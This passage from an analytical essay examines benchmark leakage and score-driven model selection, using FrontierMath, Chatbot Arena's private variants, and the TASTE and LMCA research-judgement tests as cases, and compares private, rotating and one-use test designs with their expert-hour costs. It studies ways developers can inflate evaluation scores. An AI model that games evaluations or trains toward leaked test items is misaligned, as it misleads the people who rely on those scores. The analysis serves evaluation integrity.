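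Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

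Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu apologized in the LessWrong discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material and that its employees had publicly described FrontierMath as strongly held out. One of the mathematicians doubted that even a written agreement would help much, because it was unclear how anyone would check compliance and people often train on test data without noticing.

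Other readers thought the promise missed the main issue. If OpenAI could run FrontierMath whenever it liked, it could score many small experimental models and keep the changes that helped, without training on a single problem. It would have far less information to guide its development if an outside organization scored only finished models. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That is a much stronger claim than not training on the problems, and outsiders cannot verify it.

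The effect on scores is unclear. OpenAI had claimed that o3 solved more than 25% of the problems, but Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. However, OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing time, and that the two organizations used different sets of problems (180 versus 290). Any of these differences could explain the gap without overfitting.

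It is more informative to compare how the same model did on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on those whose solutions it lacked. Epoch AI reported both results for three later OpenAI models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is a separate group of especially hard problems.

| Model | Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
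|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was no evidence of overfitting. That is correct, but the result doesn't rule out overfitting, because the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide the effect of a leak. One way to check would be to run the same comparison on models from developers who have no access to any of the problems. If those models show the same pattern, the difference comes from the problems.

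On Tiers 1–3 the gap is reversed, with scores ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. That is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it, but the data are compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on those problems. With 53 held-out problems, an advantage would have to be about 21 points for Epoch AI to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems, though not their solutions.

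Errors in the benchmark add more uncertainty. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The revision corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven others, enough to change a comparison between sets of 28 and 20 problems.

The comparison also would not show whether OpenAI had selected pipelines by their FrontierMath scores. Pipelines selected that way would probably have improved on both groups of problems, just as the models trained on half of MuSR improved on both halves.

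### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type in whatever they like, so it has no fixed items to leak. They see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into an Arena Score, much as chess federations rate players from their results. But developers could test unreleased models there under false names, see how they scored, and decide which one to release.

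Singh and colleagues sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private models from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. If a developer tests many models and publishes only the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

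LMArena disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but how much a developer can gain from that noise matters more. LMArena calculates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would raise the best score by about 11 points, and that the gain fades as new visitors vote on the released model.

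Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, but these figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 in another, although more variants should produce a larger gain. LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on a spread between models that the researchers chose arbitrarily.

The estimates differ partly because the two groups simulated different things. LMArena assumed identical models, so its 11 points come entirely from luck. Singh and colleagues assumed that the variants really differed, so their winner is partly lucky and partly better at pleasing voters. The number of votes also matters, because fewer votes mean wider margins of error. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way. If 27 equally good models had margins that wide, the top scorer would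 lead the average by a little over 20 points through luck alone, about twice LMArena's figure. Meta's actual gain can't be worked out from either calculation, because the scores of its private variants are not public.

LMArena sees selection among models that really differ as a benefit because it helps developers find their best one. This is reasonable if the developer wants to satisfy voters' preferences. The Llama 4 release showed the problem with relying on those preferences. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was a custom model optimized for human preference. They then added the publicly released version. New votes would not have corrected the custom model's score, because new voters presumably liked the same things as earlier ones.

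The operators also denied favouring large companies. They said every developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. They promised to label a score provisional until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. For these heaviest users, the fresh votes remove most of the luck from the score. Willison had criticized an earlier reply for avoiding the main point, that developers could test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants.

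Private testing also gives developers the questions that Arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. It is still a fairly clear example of training that improved performance on a related test but helped little elsewhere.

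### What developers disclose

In its public statement about o1 and o3, OpenAI at least answered the right question, whether a test guided development. Anthropic has been open in a different way, with Kutasov and colleagues reporting that two released Claude models were trained on scenarios resembling one of the company's own alignment tests. Readers therefore know to discount those models' scores on that test.

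No developer appears to have made either kind of statement about a test of research judgement. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, would be a natural place for one, as would the risk reports that some developers now issue, but none from 2026 seems to state whether the developer kept its judgement or research tests apart from decisions about training. A developer might keep them apart and not think to mention it, so the omission is not evidence of reuse, but readers cannot tell whether a published score came from the first model the developer tested or the fiftieth.

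The known cases also can't be used to estimate how common reuse is, because they became public for unusual reasons. OpenAI audited a benchmark it had helped to create, the o3 launch drew attention to who had paid for FrontierMath, and a competitor collected data from a website that anyone could visit. A company that scores its own models on its own computers leaves no such public evidence. The cases establish that developers do select models by their scores on a shared test and that contamination can go on for a long time before anyone reports it, but not how many developers avoid both.

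They also give little evidence of how much reuse would raise a score for research judgement. Chatbot Arena can gather thousands of new votes on a released model, and programmers can rewrite a faulty test. TASTE has only 92 pairs and depends on a few researchers' opinions, so luck and learned preferences could both have a larger effect on its scores. To measure that effect, a developer would have to record every model version it scored on TASTE, then test the first and last on new pairs rated by new people.

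## Private, rotating and one-use test sets

New pairs rated by new people are expensive, so test makers usually begin by limiting who can see the pairs they already have. Stronger designs replace the items on a schedule or retire them after one use. How well a design works depends on who writes the items, who sees them and what a developer learns from the scores.

### Access on request

AI safety researchers can get TASTE by filling in a form. Along with the test, Baig and colleagues share the full feedback dataset behind it, with the raters' scores, confidence levels and written comments.

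The form keeps the pairs off public web pages, where a developer's crawler could collect them by accident, but it gives little other protection. Someone who has the file can score any number of models and see which items each one got right, and Baig and colleagues won't know how many runs there were. The comments also show what each rater likes and dislikes, which makes them good material for teaching a model those preferences.

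The team behind LMCA, the test of conceptual arguments, has been more cautious. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an early LessWrong announcement by Cooper, Oesterheld and a colleague, describes what appears to be the LMCA dataset. The team had over 1,000 rated critiques and was willing to share about 500. Applicants had to read a data-sharing policy first. The team would usually consider only people or organizations it already knew, or people whose work it could evaluate very easily, and would not promise to read research proposals.

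These rules make sense for a small team without the time to vet strangers. But they select applicants by reputation rather than by how they plan to use the data. The name of an organization well known in AI safety was enough to get access, and several AI developers would presumably qualify. The shared data also included the raters' explanations and their scores before and after discussion.

### How much of LMCA outsiders receive

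The team may still be holding part of LMCA back. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes an LMCA dataset about half the size of the one that Cooper and colleagues reported in August 2026. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues used LMCA to check whether training models to avoid risk had affected their reasoning.

| Description of the dataset | Positions | Critiques | Critiques per position |
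|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, September 2025 | 442 | 951 | 2.2 |
| Cooper and colleagues, August 2026 | 560 | 1,461 | 2.6 |
| Dhoot and colleagues, 2026 | 287 | 763 | 2.7 |

Growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The dataset already had 951 critiques in September 2025 and over 1,000 when the team announced version 0.1, so a copy with 763 was probably incomplete even if it was old. The copy contained 51% of the current positions and 52% of the current critiques, close to the share the team offered in its early announcement. The simplest explanation is that the team still gives outsiders about half of the positions, with all the critiques of each.

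Dhoot and colleagues call all 763 critiques human-written, although models wrote about half of the 2025 set. They may have received or kept only the human-written critiques, but then I would expect fewer critiques per position than in the full set, and there are slightly more. Neither team explains the discrepancy, so the description may be imprecise or the copy may have been filtered.

Withholding half of the test set would let Cooper's team check for word-for-word leaks, but not for soft contamination or for a model that had learned Cooper's preferences.

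### Tests that an outside body runs

A test maker can keep better control of a test by giving nobody a copy and running every model itself. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, the position paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Kaggle, lists several tests with private questions written by domain experts, including ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam. Their makers publish neither the private questions nor the models' answers, so other researchers cannot reproduce the results.

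An outside body can also limit what developers learn from a test by counting runs, refusing to score many versions of one model, and withholding item-by-item results. These limits work only if the body is independent. An outside organization ran FrontierMath, but the developer that paid for it had most of the answers.

LMCA only partly fits this description. Its makers run the models and publish exact scores on a leaderboard, which anyone can use to guide development. Two of the six people behind the leaderboard work at Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 5 has the highest score. This doesn't suggest any impropriety, but readers can't treat the team as fully independent of Anthropic. Epoch AI also publishes LMCA scores, but takes them from the same leaderboard, so they are not a second measurement.

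If an outside body reported only whether a model had passed, the bits bound for 384 pairs would limit the error after ten answers to 12 points, compared with 29 points after ten exact scores. But a pass/fail result doesn't show how close the model was to the pass mark, and it doesn't make a small set more accurate. If the pass mark is 70%, a model with a true accuracy of 65% has about a 15% chance of passing on 92 pairs and a 2% chance on 384.

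### What a developer's servers receive

Even a strict outside body has to show the items to the model, which for most commercial models means sending them over the internet to the developer's computers. Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model this way.

Many developers let customers turn off prompt logging or storage. Sculley and colleagues argue that the test maker must still trust the developer not to change its policy and every researcher who handles the items to always use the right settings. They want the major developers to agree on a common standard against collecting or training on data that may appear in evaluations.

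TASTE leaked, by their rule, before its makers announced it. Baig and colleagues tested models from eight developers and showed each model every pair in both orders, with and without the question. Those prompts contained the proposals but not the answers, whereas the prompts in the experiment with example ratings also included the raters' scores. Every question would have served as an example twice across that experiment's three splits. Unless Baig and colleagues ran a model on their own machines, they sent its developer's servers most of what is needed to reconstruct the answer key.

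The rule is stricter than the evidence requires. A logged prompt affects a later model only if someone adds it to the training data, and nothing indicates that a developer did so with TASTE. However, outsiders can't check, and current detectors would probably miss a leak of a few dozen pairs. The rule is therefore more useful for planning tests than for judging past scores. A test maker who would no longer trust a set after a developer had seen it should plan to use it only once.

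Sculley and colleagues describe how Kaggle keeps test items hidden in some contests. Competitors submit their models, and Kaggle runs them on a system without network access, so the items never leave it. This suits models whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers in the model. The developer of a closed model would have to trust the test maker with its weights, which are its most valuable property. A third party could hold both the weights and the items in escrow, but then both sides would have to trust that party.

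Encrypting a test set prevents web crawlers from collecting readable copies of its items, so it is a good way to store or share a test. But the model has to read the items in plain text, so if it runs on the developer's computers, the developer can read them too.

Cryptography is more useful for proving that nobody changed the answers. Before the test, the maker can publish a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file of items and answers. When the maker later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the file hasn't changed. This would have mattered for LMCA, where Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from the strongest models' ratings. With a published hash and the original file, readers could see which answers had changed after the models gave theirs.

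### Replacing items on a schedule

A rotating set limits how long a leak can do damage, and its maker can publish retired items for others to inspect. Sculley and colleagues cite LiveBench as an example, which adds questions every week from sources such as recent news and papers, and withholds the newest ones.

They see two weaknesses in this approach. Recent material may already be online when a model takes the test, which breaks their rule about leaks. Many fields also lack an easy source of new questions. Research judgement has one only where the answer key comes from newly published results, as in a date-split test. If the key comes from expert ratings, researchers have to read and rate proposals again for each new edition.

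The Conceptual Reasoning Index, the leaderboard that includes LMCA, plans a different kind of rotation. It combines three tests:

- LMCA counts for 60% of the index.
- ACCoRD counts for 20% and measures whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model should not think that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The index uses 567 checks that the team approved by hand, out of nearly 14,000 that models generated.
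- DTBench counts for 20% and has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, mostly situations in which someone can predict a model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself.

Cooper and colleagues plan to add new tests, retire those on which models approach the highest possible score, and perhaps change the weights. DTBench is close to that point, since Fable 5 answers 98% of its questions correctly. The team loosely estimates that scores on LMCA will start to reach the maximum in about a year.

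This plan keeps the index useful for ranking models, but it is not designed to stop leaks. High scores trigger retirement whether they come from better reasoning or memory, but a leaked test on which models still score 70 would stay in the index. Retiring a test also doesn't correct the scores models earned on it earlier, so a high final score needs as much scrutiny as any other.

### Comparing one edition with the next

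Once the items change, a higher score may mean a better model or easier items. The same problem arises when a team changes the parts of an index. Suppose a model scores 65 on LMCA, 75 on ACCoRD and 98 on DTBench (invented figures). Its index score is 0.6 × 65 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.2 × 98, or 73.6. If the team removes DTBench and keeps the other two weights in proportion, LMCA counts for 75% and ACCoRD for 25%, and the model's score falls to 67.5.

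That drop of about 6 points is nearly three times the margin of error that Cooper and colleagues give for the leading model's score. They report that scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and a drop this large would interrupt that trend even though no model had become worse. They could avoid this by recalculating every old score with the new weights. This is easy when a test is removed, but adding one means running the old models on it, and some may no longer be available.

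Cooper and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they would probably add harder arguments to later releases of LMCA to keep the highest achievable score above the best models' scores. A model that scored the same on the 2025 release and a later one might therefore have improved. LMCA's scoring has changed from error measures in 2025 to the correlation with expert ratings that the index now uses.

The team also kept some of its prompts private, including the instructions for rating critiques behind its published results, so Dhoot and colleagues wrote their own. They warn that their absolute scores are not comparable with the original ones, and use LMCA only to compare a model before and after training. This is a sensible use of a private test, since both versions are rated on the same items with the same instructions.

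Two editions of a small test are hard to compare even when the same method produced both. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its scores on two independent sets of 92 pairs will often differ by 10 points, and about one time in twenty by more than 14. Running several models on both editions helps to estimate which edition is easier, but adding models helps less than one might expect because they all face the same unusual items.

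Test makers can compare scores across editions by keeping some old items in the new one as a common reference, but those items have had the most time to leak. It is safer to give the new edition to a few frozen older models that cannot have trained on it, and to measure how often fresh experts agree with each edition's answer key. A model's score of 70% is closer to expert performance when experts score 77% than when they score 90%.

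### New items with the same raters

Rotating the test items does not stop a model from learning its raters' preferences if the raters stay the same. If R1 rated a completely new edition of TASTE, a model that had learned R1's low opinion of synthetic data could still use that knowledge, even though the new items were secret.

Publishing retired editions makes this worse. Each one adds several hundred ratings by the same people, and a developer could train on all of them before the next edition. LMCA grew by 510 critiques between September 2025 and August 2026. If Cooper's team removed none, its totals for each date imply that she rated about 500 of the new ones. The larger set gives a more precise score but also contains more evidence about how one person judges arguments.

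New raters solve most of this problem, provided that they don't share the old raters' preferences. A test maker would also need old and new raters to judge some of the same items, to learn whether a change in scores came from the models or the raters. This is the fresh-rater test described earlier, repeated at every edition.

Rotation blocks word-for-word leaks of the new items and removes any advantage a developer had gained by luck on the old ones, but it doesn't block soft contamination. If the same program writes proposals for every edition, training on old editions could raise scores on new ones without improving judgement elsewhere, as training on half of MuSR did for the other half.

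### The case for using a set once

Sculley and colleagues argue that no published, fixed test can be safe from leaks, however careful its makers are. They want the field to prefer repeatable procedures to repeatable tests. The procedure would supply fresh tasks for many teams to attempt at the same time, so leaks after the results were in would not matter.

Running models in parallel also avoids the problem of comparing editions, at least among the models that take part, because all of them are tested on the same items and none could have trained on those items beforehand. Sculley and colleagues accept that the result describes one moment and that nobody can repeat the test later under the same conditions. They would give up reproducibility for a result they can trust if they had to choose.

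In several contests, the answers did not exist when the teams submitted their models. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do, and laboratories published the answers over the following months. The Konwinski Prize freezes programming models for three months, then tests them on problems that programmers reported in the meantime.

These contests show that the design is practical, but not how much it improves validity. Sculley and colleagues do not compare the same models' scores on a fresh set and an old one. Their case against fixed tests is based on leaks rather than adaptive reuse, so it strongly supports using fresh items but gives less reason to retire a set that has never left an isolated machine.

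Fresh items can also give away their answers. In a Kaggle contest about detecting signals from space, the organizers inserted artificial signals into real recordings and matched their averages. A small difference in how the computer stored the numbers still distinguished the recordings with inserted signals from those without. Thousands of competitors examine a Kaggle contest, so somebody usually finds such flaws. A test of research judgement with eight developers would have far fewer people looking for them, and a model might exploit a difference in length or style that nobody noticed.

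### Objections to competitions

One of the four objections Sculley and colleagues answer is that researchers already publish new benchmarks almost every day, which could provide the steady supply of tasks. They reply that each benchmark loses its value once it is public, so models need to be tested before then.

Another objection is that a deadline shuts out good late entries. They report that combining submissions from Kaggle contests gave results little or no better than the top entries, and conclude that the contests had already extracted nearly all the available signal, but they give no figures. This reply also doesn't address the difficulty for AI developers, who release models throughout the year. A model released a month after the contest has no score, and a developer deciding whether to defer to it can't use its predecessor's results.

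A third objection is that crowd-voted sites such as Chatbot Arena already provide a constant supply of new questions. Sculley and colleagues answer that an anonymous crowd can't provide the specialist knowledge and carefully built cases that a demanding test needs. This is clearly right for research judgement, since few visitors could rank two plans for defending against prompt injection.

Sculley and colleagues argue that shared, controlled tests help the whole field learn why models succeed or fail. This is their response to the final objection, that only performance in real use counts and organizations should therefore evaluate models for themselves. Relying on real use is also risky because, by the time it reveals that a system has poor research judgement, people may already defer to the system and have stopped checking its work.

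They don't discuss a more serious difficulty for research judgement. They define a competition as a task with an objective way to rank the entries, which exists for protein functions and programming problems but not for expert opinions about proposals. Their closest example to ranking opinions is a contest to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The organizers scored it on conversations collected after the deadline, so nobody could have seen the answers in advance. But the contest still rewarded teams for learning what voters like, and a one-use set with familiar raters would also reward learning those raters' preferences.

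Independence is also a concern. All the authors did this work at Kaggle, which runs such competitions and belongs to Google, a developer of leading models. A test used to decide whether to trust Google's models should be hosted by another organization, though the affiliation doesn't refute the authors' argument.

### A one-use test of research judgement

The same ideas could produce a stronger version of TASTE, in which the answer key doesn't exist until after the models have answered:

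1. Each developer names one final model and makes no further changes to it.
2. An outside body writes new questions and proposals.
3. Every model scores every proposal, and the body publishes a hash of the scores.
4. Experts whose ratings no developer has used rate the same proposals without seeing the models' scores.
5. The body selects the pairs on which an expert is confident, marks the models, publishes everything and retires the set.

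Models have to score proposals one at a time because nobody knows in advance which pairs will pass the confidence filter. Baig and colleagues tried this format, asking models to score each proposal from 1 to 5 and counting the higher-scored proposal in each pair as the model's choice. Fable 5 matched the key on 58% of pairs, close to its 60% when it saw both proposals together.

With this design, sending the prompts to the developer's servers does almost no harm, because the prompts contain no verdicts and the set is out of use by the time a developer could train on them. New raters also make learned preferences much less useful. A developer could still train beforehand against a grader it built to imitate safety researchers' preferences, and would gain wherever the new raters shared those preferences.

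Using each set once doesn't help if a developer can keep trying. Suppose the pass mark is again 70%, a model's true accuracy is 65%, and each attempt uses a fresh set of 92 pairs. The model has a 15% chance of passing on one attempt but a 56% chance of passing at least once in five. Each score is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, but reporting only the best one misleads people. The outside body therefore has to register every attempt in advance and publish all the results.

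### What it would cost

Judging roughly from the schedule that Baig and colleagues used, each pair that passed their filters took about one hour of expert time. With four researchers for each of 45 questions, there were 180 sets of ratings. Every five sets took 2.5 hours, including an hour of discussion, for a total of 90 expert hours. The filters left 92 pairs.

The number of pairs needed depends on the margin of error. For a score near 50%, with 95% confidence and independent pairs, it is:

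n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / margin²

| Margin of error | Independent pairs | Expert hours at TASTE's yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 94 |
| 5 points | 384 | 375 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | 1,040 |

A margin of error of 5 points would therefore take about 375 hours, or about a working week for each of ten researchers. Ten such tests a year would occupy about two researchers full-time. For a model that scores near the expert level of 77%, 272 pairs, taking 266 hours, would be enough, because scores vary less the further they are from 50%.

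These figures are probably too low. If TASTE's 92 overlapping pairs gave only as much information as 46 independent ones, as in the earlier illustration, the time needed for a 5-point margin would double to 750 hours. The estimate also leaves out recruiting the experts, writing and checking the questions, and running the test. Finding raters may be harder than paying them, because a rater no longer counts as new once a developer has studied their judgements.

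Skipping the discussions would save 36 of TASTE's 90 hours, but discussion helped Baig and colleagues reach ratings that other researchers agreed with. Using one rater per item would save more. Cooper and colleagues estimate that rating a short argument takes 5 to 15 minutes, so one person could rate 384 of them in about 64 hours. But when the ratings depend on one person's judgement, a model gains more from learning that person's preferences.

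Experimental results would remove the dependence on taste, but getting them would take much more work. The experiments behind the unpublished pairs that Wen and colleagues used took an average of 103 hours per idea. At that rate, 384 pairs would take about 40,000 hours, even if only one idea in each pair needed a new experiment. It would take less work to follow CAFA 5 and ask models to predict experiments that laboratories are going to run anyway. However, this would cover only ideas that somebody had already judged worth funding, and it would leave out conceptual research.

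A one-use set takes too much expert time for everyday decisions. A developer could use private or rotating sets to guide development and save a one-use test for deciding whether to hand a domain of research over to an AI system. Even 750 hours of expert work is small compared with the harm from trusting the wrong system, although the developer would have to arrange the experts well in advance.

The table compares the designs for a set of 384 pairs, assuming the pairs are independent. None of the designs prevents soft contamination, because people will keep writing publicly about what makes research good.

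| Design | Leaked items | Training or selection on scores | Learned rater preferences | Expert hours | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access on request | Stops accidental copying from the web | Not blocked | Not blocked, and shared comments help the model | 375 once | Everyone who has a copy |
| Private set run by an outside body | Blocked if developers' servers keep no copies | Limited if the body restricts runs and feedback | Not blocked | 375 once | The body, its funders and the developers' data policies |
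| Rotating set, same raters | New items protected until first use | Luck on old items disappears | Not blocked, and old editions help the model | 375 per edition | The maker's link between editions |
| Rotating set, new raters | New items protected until first use | Luck on old items disappears | Mostly blocked if tastes differ | 375 per edition, plus overlap with old raters | The link between editions and the new raters' competence |
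| One-use set, same raters | Blocked | Blocked if every attempt counts | Not blocked | 375 per decision | The body that registers attempts |
| One-use set, new raters after the deadline | Blocked, including verdicts | Blocked if every attempt counts | Mostly blocked if tastes differ | 375 per decision | The body and the new raters' competence |
| One-use set, experimental results | Blocked if results stay secret | Blocked if every attempt counts | Blocked | About 40,000 per decision, or less with experiments already planned | The body and the laboratories that hold the results |
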